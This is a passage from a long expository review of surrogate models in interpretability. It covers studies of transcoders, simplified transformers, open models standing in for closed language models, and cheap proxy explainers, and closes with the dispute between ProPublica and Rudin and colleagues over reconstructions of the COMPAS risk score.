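A built example can prove that a kind of error is possible and show what causes it, but it can't show how common the error is in a large model. Some of the shortcuts described here would need many more features at scale. The network for two XOR pairs has five units, and a lookup table can imitate its output with only four features. With 20 pairs, the same design would have 41 units, while a lookup table with one feature for each true case would need 2²⁰, or about a million. The true steps might then be easier for a surrogate with a limited number of features to learn. However, some phrases, such as those in the MIT licence, occur so often in the text a language model processes that memorising them is still efficient.

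Méloux and colleagues' counts are also hard to extrapolate to language models. The counts rise with the size of the network and fall with the number of tasks, and a language model is both very large and trained on a wide variety of text. Méloux and colleagues accept that the ambiguity might disappear in such models, but argue that anyone who expects this should demonstrate it.

Real surrogates also make more than one kind of error at once. The toy transcoder matched its network's outputs perfectly, so all its errors were about mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to GPT-2 small. Researchers had already partly worked out how that model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They had found neurons that promote years above the starting one and suppress those below it.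 The transcoder reached a token accuracy of only 59% when it replaced the model's MLPs, but it recovered features that favour larger numbers. However, one influential feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison, and another favoured small numbers. These features might be shortcuts like the ones in the toy networks. They might also appear because Goodfire selected features by their influence on this one prompt about 1711. The earlier account of GPT-2 is too incomplete to show which explanation is right.

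Small models can mislead researchers for reasons unrelated to their size. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, revisits InceptionV1, an early image model that helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in models with later improvements to the architecture but no more units or training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that design flaws in InceptionV1 and weak tools caused the original confusion. If it is right, researchers spent years treating a peculiarity of one network as a general fact about neural networks, and built tools such as transcoders partly in response.

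## Experiments on trained networks and language models

Most networks that people want to explain came out of ordinary training, and nobody has a full account of their mechanism to check a surrogate against. Researchers can still test a surrogate's predictions by trying unfamiliar inputs, deleting part of an input or changing a value inside the network, and seeing whether the surrogate and the network respond alike.

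### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained networks did this perfectly on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and almost perfectly on new patterns. On strings nested more than ten deep, their accuracy was about 75%.

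The researchers then simplified the attention step in the second layer. For each position in a string, attention computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector, and a position draws information from the positions whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors for 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which they varied most, and discarded the other directions. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original kept working, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Sorting the vectors into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect.

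This seems to happen because the directions with the most variation carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or an even depth. That is often enough to find the right bracket in an ordinary string. The network also uses finer distinctions, but these account for so little of the variation in familiar data that the simplification drops them. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded.

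In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues made each position draw only on its single best match, instead of blending information from several. This version agreed closely with the original network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. Studying it would therefore lead someone to overestimate how well the network handles new inputs, whereas the four-dimensional version would lead them to underestimate it.

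They repeated the first experiment on somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention unit at a time, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Java functions with deeper nesting caused no such drop, perhaps because the surrounding code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The worst case was a unit that appears to copy earlier text. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

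These networks were tiny even by 2024 standards, and Friedman and colleagues changed only one component at a time. Their result is still a clear example of a surrogate that matches the network on familiar data because those data don't test the part it gets wrong.

### Substitutes for closed language models

Researchers who can query a closed language model but can't inspect its internals often study an open model instead, hoping that their findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested whether this works, using eleven models from 2024 and 2025: four from the Llama family, four from Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and one version of Google's Gemini. They couldn't include the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces don't provide the token probabilities that the tests require.

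Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 short passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". For a prompt x, they computed a model's log-odds

ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

and then deleted one sentence at a time, including the sentences of the instructions and the question. The attribution of sentence i is the resulting change:

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

If the log-odds are 4 with a sentence and 1 without it, its attribution is 3, meaning that the sentence pushed the model towards "true". The prompts contained 27,516 sentences in all. With S for the surrogate, T for the target and r² for the squared correlation, the study compares models at four levels:

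| Level | Formula | Access needed | Median on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | r²( ℓ_S, ℓ_T ) | Probabilities from both | 0.718 |
| Attribution fidelity | r²( Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T ) | Probabilities from both | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic fidelity, for attention α | r²( α_S, α_T ) | Internal values of both | 0.904 |
| Cross-level fidelity | r²( α_S, Δℓ_T ) | Internal values of S, probabilities from T | 0.002 |

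Fidelity varied widely among the pairs behind these medians. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters had a prediction fidelity of 0.956 and an attribution fidelity of 0.826, while the smallest Qwen model agreed with hardly any other model on either predictions or attributions. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity for all 55 pairs.

### Why the gap closes

Grouping the questions by correct answer removes most of the gap between predictions and attributions, and also restricting them to questions both models answer correctly reverses the gap.

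| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right | 0.883 | 0.586 |
| Both right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two models both return log-odds of about 5 when the answer is "true" and about −5 when it is "false", and that half the answers are "true". Around those values, their outputs vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the variation in one model is unrelated to the variation in the other. Then

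r² = ( 25 / (25 + 4) )² = 0.74

although one model's confidence reveals nothing about the other's once the answer is known. Among the "true" questions alone, r² would be zero. Attributions are less exposed to this effect because they are differences. Whatever a model adds to its log-odds for a "true" answer is present both before and after the deletion, so it cancels.

When both models are right and the answer is always "true", their log-odds are all positive and can differ only in confidence, on which the models agree poorly. Deleting a sentence can still have any effect from none to a complete change of answer, so attributions vary enough for models to agree on them. The two columns are therefore not on a common scale, and the gap between them is weak evidence that models agree more on answers than on reasons.

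Comparing attribution fidelity with its own limits is more informative. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and found that random variation between runs would still allow a score of at least 0.913 for any pair. Two models can also agree for uninteresting reasons. For example, deleting the question moves both models away from whatever answer they gave. When the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences with the same position and role, on prompts with the same answers, a score of 0.175 remained. For passage sentences alone, the real score was 0.404 and the shuffled score was 0.017. The models therefore agree moderately on which evidence matters, well above chance but well below the limit set by noise.

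When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. The drop was just as large among open models, whose outputs don't vary between runs. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. On a set of difficult inference problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the shifts that new instructions caused in their outputs had a squared correlation of 0.095.

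Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose between substitutes. Across the 55 pairs, its ranking almost matched the ranking by attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, ranking first doesn't show that a substitute is good enough.

### Why attention is a poor guide

Attention patterns were far more similar across models than attributions were. Even the smallest Qwen model attended to the same sentences as the larger Qwen models. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

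Part of the reason is that attributions can be negative, while attention weights cannot. A sentence that strongly supports "true" and one that strongly supports "false" may receive equal attention. When the researchers looked only at the size of each attribution, average attention explained about 20% of the variation. Some of that came from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. For passage sentences alone, attention explained about 14%.

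Attention also shows only where a model gathers information from. What matters to the answer is how later steps use it. Let z be the vector from which the model computes its answer, Δz the change that a deletion causes in it, and v the direction that separates "true" from "false". Then

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos( Δz, v )

A deletion that moves z at right angles to v doesn't change the log-odds, however far it moves z. Agreement between models was fairly good on how far each deletion moved z (median r² of 0.843) but much weaker on the angle (0.201). Much of the agreement on distance comes from the instructions, because deleting them moves z a long way in every model. For passage sentences, the median r² for distance was 0.599.

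Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access–validity inversion". Measurements that require access to a model's internals look reassuringly similar across models, but deleting text, a test that requires only the output probabilities, reveals more about what the answers depend on.

### When a substitute works

Agreement between a surrogate and its target can vary widely between prompts, which averages hide. Chlenski and colleagues examined Qwen 2.5 14B as a substitute for GPT-4o, and sorted the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. On that top third, guessing would score 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would score 63%. Results were similar for five other target models. Sorting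 by Qwen's confidence did not identify the questions on which the models relied on the same sentence, because a model can be confident without depending on any one sentence.

The method works mainly for "true" answers. A passage usually states a true fact in one place, but a "false" answer may rest on something the passage never mentions, which no deletion can expose. The method also works badly for errors, especially those the substitute doesn't share, which may be the ones an investigator most wants to understand. When a target model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched 66–80% of the time.

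### Cheap proxies for expensive models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, which aims to reduce the cost of explaining a model's outputs. A LIME explanation typically requires querying the model on about 1,000 altered copies of the input, so explaining GPT-4o's outputs on 50 long prompts would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100. They propose running LIME or KernelSHAP on a small, cheap model, the *proxy*, and using the explanation for the expensive one.

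They don't use every proxy on every input. A first check, made once for each task, compares two explanations of the same inputs, one made from the proxy and one from the target. Let q be the share of altered copies on which an explanation predicts the target's output. For up to 50 inputs, the program calculates

d = q_proxy − 0.9 · q_target

and accepts the proxy if a 95% confidence interval for the average of d is entirely above zero. A second check applies to each new input. If the proxy and the target give different answers, the program goes back to the target and pays the full price for an explanation.

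With these checks, Liu and colleagues report that proxy explanations reach over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost for GPT-4o. The 90% is relative to explanations made from GPT-4o itself, as these examples show for LIME with Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy:

| Task | Explanation from the proxy | Explanation from GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 89.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
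| Multiple-choice exam questions | 80.8% | 88.0% | 92% |
| Short answers to factual questions | 89.4% | 97.7% | 92% |

The cost figure matches their average for local proxies, which they count as free. On the exam questions, screening and falling back to GPT-4o still cost about 18% of the full price.

The second check makes a large difference where models often disagree. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered copies 58.6% of the time without this check and 73.4% of the time with it. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted them 80.4% of the time. But the check also changes which questions are in the test. Questions on which a small model and GPT-4o agree may be easier to explain by any method, so better-matched explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

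### How far the two results conflict

Liu and colleagues' 90% and Chlenski and colleagues' 0.451 measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues test whether an explanation from one model predicts the other model's answers to altered copies of an input, while Chlenski and colleagues test whether a deletion changes both models' log-odds by corresponding amounts.

An explanation can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose GPT-4o scores a film review by starting at 2, adding 1 if it contains "warm" and 0.2 if it contains "funny", and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. A small model uses the same rule with the two words' values swapped. Both models call every version of the review positive, whichever words are removed. An explanation of the small model therefore predicts GPT-4o's answers perfectly while ranking the words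 in the wrong order. A surrogate that mentions no words and always answers "positive" would predict them equally well. High prediction scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often altering the review changes the target's answer.

Liu and colleagues also exclude proxies that fail on a task and inputs on which the models disagree, while Chlenski and colleagues' main figures include every pair and every question. This selection explains only part of the contrast in results. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity rose to 0.586, but the models still disagreed a lot about the effects of deletions.

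Liu and colleagues' test doesn't establish that a proxy with "90% fidelity" produces a list of important words that is 90% right, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The studies agree that a proxy is more trustworthy when it gives the same answer as the target, and that the hardest cases are those where the two disagree. Liu and colleagues send these cases back to the target, and Chlenski and colleagues found that a proxy explains the target's errors badly unless it makes the same errors.

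Liu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring input reliance. They used the explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts, stopping before its performance fell below 90% of its original level. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 55% of the examples using explanations from the proxy and 60% using explanations from GPT-4o. They describe the proxy as reaching 91.3% of GPT-4o's performance. But they could already delete 46% by choosing examples at random, so the proxy's explanations achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that GPT-4o's did.

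In a second experiment, they planted harmful examples in the prompts and used explanations to choose which examples to remove. GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews was then 94.0% with the proxy's explanations, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own and 87.1% with random deletion. The closeness of the first two scores is only limited evidence that the proxy describes how GPT-4o works, since a misleading example is likely to harm most models, and a proxy could detect it without resembling GPT-4o in any other way.

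### A surrogate fitted to a language model

The substitutes in both studies were existing models, and a surrogate trained to copy a particular target might match it better. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) describes such surrogates for language models that classify texts. The program, ProtoSurE, splits a text into sentences and compares each with a set of *prototypes*. It learns these vectors from the training texts and describes each one by the sentence most similar to it. In one illustration, a sentence about a spotless hotel room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the class "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. ProtoSurE is trained to agree with the target's classifications, and it also receives scores for how much each word influenced the target.

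Across four open language models and four datasets, the surrogates gave the same classification as their targets 89.6% of the time. Wei and colleagues also checked whether the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked as important were the ones whose deletion affected the target most. The average rank correlation between importance and the effect of deletion was only 0.099. For Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, the surrogate matched 93.5% of the target's classifications, but the correlation was −0.035.

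The deletion test itself may partly explain that contrast. Wei and colleagues also applied it to several other explanation methods, including *occlusion*, which scores words by removing them from the target's own input. Occlusion's correlations were slightly lower on average than ProtoSurE's, even though a method that queries the target directly in this way should do well on a test about deletions. A low score on the test therefore can't establish that a surrogate misdescribes the target. ProtoSurE did better on an insertion test, which adds sentences instead of removing them, with an average correlation of 0.330.

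### Perturbing a replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues could test their surrogates more directly because they had full access to Anthropic's models. Their best replacement model for the 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original half the time. Agreement would be higher on ordinary text, because the test set excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

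They also checked whether attribution graphs predict the effects of interventions on the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph assigned was 0.72. This is decent support for the graphs, but the comparison ignored whether a feature raised or lowered another one. Also, because the researchers held attention patterns fixed, direct connections between features were almost certain to pass, so the test is informative mainly about indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third.

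In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the local replacement model, which matches it exactly on one prompt. They made the same small change inside both models and measured how each model's internal values changed in response. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With every further layer, errors in direction built up gradually, while errors in size became, in the researchers' word, "catastrophically" large.

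Making the transcoder bigger did not fix this. Larger versions chose the same next token as the original more often, but matched its response to changes slightly less well. So in a real language model, a surrogate's outputs improved while its account of how internal values affect one another did not.

The individual case studies gave better results. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the same size but its last digit changed, as the graph's separate paths for approximate size and last digit imply. The new digit, 8, is the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

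These experiments confirm which groups of features matter and roughly what they do, but they don't test the strengths in the graph very strictly. The researchers often had to set features to the negative of their normal value because setting them to zero had too little effect, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

Ameisen and colleagues also give examples of graphs that may be wrong or uninformative. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a surrogate made of per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole chain to features in the first layer. The researchers accept that if the model itself has such a chain, the shorter account is unfaithful, much like the skipped step in the toy network for two XOR pairs. In another example, the model refused a request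 for malware written in deliberately garbled text. Nearly everything in the graph for the garbled words consisted of corrections instead of features, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the text they had used to train the transcoder.

### Copying a network without its advantage

A surrogate can also match a network's outputs well but leave out what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh defines a network's *linearity score* as the R² of the best linear surrogate, measured against the network's outputs. In a first test, a network learned the curve y = x · sin(x) with an R² of 0.98 against the data. Its linearity score was −0.01, which indicates that no linear formula describes the network.

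The more misleading cases have high scores. For the network that predicted medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92, leaving 8% of the variation in the network's output unexplained. The network itself explained only an additional 9% of the variation in costs compared with an ordinary linear model. The part the surrogate misses is therefore about large enough to contain everything the network gained by being nonlinear. Despite its high fidelity, the surrogate won't explain why the network beats a linear model.

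The same fidelity can also go with opposite results on accuracy, as with the network for California house prices, which was trained only on the middle 80% of incomes. This table gives root-mean-square errors against true prices, so lower is better.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
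| Highest tenth | 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate copied the network about equally well in the first and last rows. It was much less accurate than the network on the middle range but more accurate on the richest areas, where the network did badly. This difference between copying the network and predicting prices accurately is a separate problem from getting the inputs or the mechanism wrong, and it matters to anyone who wants to use a surrogate to learn how the prices themselves work.

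## The COMPAS risk score and the models fitted to it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and courts in the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It is not a neural network and is probably quite a simple formula, but its vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the calculations as a trade secret. Anyone who wants to know how it uses a defendant's age or record therefore has to fit a model to its outputs. Researchers can query a language model as often as they like, but outsiders studying COMPAS have had only the scores it had already produced, for people whose questionnaires they could only partly reconstruct. Two groups fitted models to scores from the same Florida county and came to opposite conclusions about race.

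### ProPublica's regression

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to public criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) presents a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants who were awaiting trial. It predicts whether a defendant's score was "low" or something higher:

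log-odds of a higher score = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior crimes) + 0.221 (if female) − 0.311 (if charged with a misdemeanour) + 0.686 (if the person reoffended within two years)

The full model also has terms for other racial groups, with white defendants as the baseline. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score, after controlling for prior crimes, future reoffending, age and gender. For a separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

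The 45% matches the equation's result for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior crimes who is charged with a felony and does not reoffend. The equation gives him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. If he has ten prior crimes, the chances are 76% and 84%, so he is only 10% more likely to get a higher score if he is black.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats this regression as a failed explanation of COMPAS. That is a little unfair to ProPublica. Its news story on the analysis, *Machine Bias*, reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores. The regression also includes reoffending that happened after COMPAS calculated the score, so it can't have been meant as a copy of the formula. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters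 were looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables. But it also says that age, gender and criminal history could not explain the gap they found. That conclusion is justified only if the regression represents the effects of those factors correctly.

### The lower edge of the plot

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, started from a formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. With numbered weights, it reads:

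violent score = −w₁ · age − w₂ · (age at first arrest) + w₃ · (history of violence) + w₄ · (vocation and education) + w₅ · (history of noncompliance)

The last three inputs are *subscales*, which COMPAS compiles from groups of questionnaire items. The general score uses the same two ages with a different set of subscales. The formula produces a raw score, which COMPAS converts to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores in a local population.

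They could have fitted a regression to the raw scores, but they lacked many of the questionnaire answers. If those answers are correlated with age, a fitted model will use age as a proxy for them and get the effect of age wrong. This is the problem of correlated inputs again, but with one of the inputs missing from the data.

Rudin and colleagues found a way around the missing answers. For a defendant whose first arrest is the current one and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale, the formula depends only on age, and the score is −(w₁ + w₂) · age plus a constant. Everyone else of the same age should score higher, because only the two age terms can lower a score and a defendant's age at first arrest can't exceed their current age. The lower edge of a plot of every defendant's score against age should therefore be a straight line, whatever the missing answers are.

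The edge was curved. Rudin and colleagues fitted a line with two bends to it, using 100 people with no recorded criminal history:

| Age | Change in general score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.3 | −0.056 |
| 33.3 to 49.8 | −0.033 |
| Over 49.8 | −0.021 |

A 2018 draft by Rudin, Wang and Coker gives −0.032 for the middle segment. The lowest score falls by 0.56 points between ages 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 50 and 60. The slope changes more for the violent score, from −0.205 before about age 22 to −0.026 after 48.

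The data include more young defendants than old ones, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme scores, which could bend the edge by itself. Rudin and colleagues tested this in the draft by using at most 150 people of each age, and the edge hardly moved. At many ages, several people also had exactly the same lowest score, as expected if they had all reached the minimum.

### From a wrong age term to a race effect

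If an analyst gets the shape of the age effect wrong, the error can turn up as an effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age. It is 9 at age 20, falls steadily to 3 at age 40 and stays there. An analyst has six defendants from two groups, and fits a model with a straight-line effect of age and a term for group A:

| Group | Age | True score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 8 |
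| A | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 1 |

The best fit by least squares is

score = 10 − 0.15 × age + 1 (if in group A)

The three 40-year-olds have the same true score, but the model adds a point for the one in group A. A straight line can't fit the curved relationship between age and score, and because the groups differ in age, the group term can absorb some of the error. If the analyst used the right curve for age, the group term would be zero.

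The error can also go the other way. If group A had one 20-year-old and two 40-year-olds, and group B had one 40-year-old and two 60-year-olds, the same method would subtract a point for group A. So a wrong age term does not mean that the race effect is too large.

ProPublica divided age into three bands. The published version of the reconstruction recognises this, but its draft and Rudin's 2018 paper both say ProPublica used a straight line. Bands cause a similar problem, because they treat everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both are in the middle band, but on the reconstructed curve the lowest possible score is about a third of a point higher at 27 than at 33. If black defendants in that band are also younger on average, which seems likely, the regression would attribute part of the age effect to race. The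 bands therefore probably inflate the race effect, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Results with and without race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from the criminal history they had, with and without race as an input. The most direct check would have been to add the curved age term to ProPublica's regression and see how far the race coefficient falls. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the four kinds of model, in raw points.

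| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race lowers the error every time, but only by 2–3%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

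This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small gain in accuracy can go with a sizeable gap between groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Adding a group term to a linear model then lowers the mean squared error by at most a quarter of the squared gap between otherwise similar people. For the general score, the linear model's mean squared error fell by

0.573² − 0.562² ≈ 0.0125

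which requires a gap of at least 2 × √0.0125, or about 0.22 points. On the reconstructed curve, that is what a defendant in their twenties would gain by being four years younger. The real data include more than two racial groups, so this is only a rough guide, but the table doesn't rule out a gap that would matter to a defendant.

Such a gap wouldn't have to come from race itself. Rudin and colleagues had 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one. They had none of the items on work, education or drug use, such as one that asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. They expected these answers to be highly correlated with race. If they are, black defendants could get higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record because of their answers about jobs and schooling. ProPublica would then be right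 that there is a disparity, even though the formula doesn't use race, as Rudin and colleagues argued.

### The vendor's replies

The missing items could also distort the curve. The argument from the lower edge requires that, at most ages, someone in the data has the safest possible answer to every question, including the ones Rudin and colleagues couldn't see. Some of those questions ask whether the person finished high school and how much they worked in the past year. If hardly any 18-year-olds could give the safest answer to all of them, the edge would be too high at young ages, and a straight line would look bent. Rudin and colleagues think the edge is too smooth for this explanation, but they accept that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

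The company's 2020 response partly confirmed the curve. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues quote Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who replied for Northpointe that the formula in the guide was an "informal description" and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. This suggests that COMPAS transforms age before using it, though the company didn't say how. Rudin and colleagues answer that the guide prints an equation, which a practitioner or reporter could easily take literally.

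Two of the company's other points expose weaknesses in the reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues had argued that their curve captures the whole effect of age, because adding age as an input hardly helped their models predict the rest of the score. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that those models always had age at first arrest as an input, which is correlated with current age and could have served as a substitute for it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

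The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had reported that both scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which is surprising for a program that predicts crime. When they recounted using arrests, the general score showed a somewhat clearer lower edge, and they now think cleaner records might reveal how it uses criminal history. The dependence may therefore have seemed weak partly because of their data.

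According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring process. But that does not help defendants. Rudin and colleagues cite the 2016 Wisconsin case *Loomis*, in which the court required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn that the company had kept the weighting of factors secret.

### Error rates without a surrogate

ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on its regression. It counted how often the score was wrong, treating any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending:

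| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |

These percentages compare scores with later events, so any formula that produced the same scores would give the same percentages. People dispute whether they show unfairness. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had neglected the difference in reoffending rates between the groups. Among defendants with a higher score, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a higher score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other critics, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased.

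Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Because black defendants in the county were younger, the rule produced gaps in error rates of about 10 percentage points, in the same directions as the gaps for COMPAS and about half as large. They also cite a simple rule based on age and prior crimes, whose gaps were as large as those for COMPAS. A program can thus produce unequal error rates without using race, but a wrong score still harms defendants who did not reoffend.

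### Two surrogates for one score

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to construct their misleading explanations deliberately, but nothing suggests that ProPublica set out to mislead anyone. Age bands are a common choice in regressions, and Rudin and colleagues could find the problem only because ProPublica had published its data and code. The case shows that an ordinary modelling choice can be enough to put a race effect in doubt, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

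The reconstruction is a surrogate too. It is better supported on age, where it rests on a sharp pattern in the scores and the company's reply also supports it. But even there, many curves would fit about as well. For example, −1.4 times the natural logarithm of age falls by 0.71, 0.57 and 0.48 over the ranges 20–33, 33–50 and 50–70, while the bent line falls by 0.74, 0.55 and 0.42. On race, the reconstruction shows that a second model fits the scores, but this doesn't prove the first was wrong. Rudin and colleagues mention a separate study in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models of a given kind that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend on race the most and the least. Nobody can tell from the recorded scores which of these models, if any, resembles the program, but the company could settle the question by publishing the formula.

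## Whether an inexact surrogate can still help its users

Rudin's criticism of ProPublica's regression is part of a broader argument against using surrogates to explain high-stakes decisions at all. Some philosophers answer that an inexact account can still give understanding, as a simplified equation does in physics. Researchers have also tested whether such explanations improve people's judgements, with mixed results.

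### Rudin's argument

The argument goes as follows:

1. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original.
2. Any surrogate that people use alongside the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, so they can't trust the original either.
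3. Even a surrogate that agrees almost everywhere may use completely different features.

A perfect copy does make the original unnecessary for prediction, provided people can read it. For example, Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm turns a random forest into a single tree, and anyone who has that tree no longer needs the forest to make predictions. But Rudin also writes that an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original. The tree isn't faithful in that sense, because it doesn't combine votes from many trees as the forest does. The argument also applies only to surrogates for the whole model. A formula that exactly matches a network near one loan application can't replace the network for all the others.

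When a surrogate agrees with the original model on 90% of cases, anyone who can still run the original can compare the two outputs on the case at hand and discard the explanation if they differ. Disagreements stay hidden only on cases nobody has run yet, which matter mainly to someone using the surrogate to forecast the original's output. A bad explanation also doesn't show that the original is untrustworthy, since one can test the original's predictions against real outcomes. But Rudin is too generous to surrogates in granting that one with 90% agreement explains the original most of the time. If different features can lead to the same output, some of the explanations for that 90% may be wrong as well.

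The strongest part of the argument is that a surrogate can match a model closely and still cite a feature the model never uses. This follows from the proof about correlated inputs. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A surrogate could match it closely with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the model never uses race. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and methods that vary each feature separately, such as the tabular version of LIME, are less prone to it than others.

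Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The rule about race would then be a statement about who gets high scores, which could be true and worth knowing. These names suit a regression on recorded scores. They fit LIME less well, because it measures the effects of changing the input, and they fit transcoders even less, which researchers use to make claims about a network's intermediate steps.

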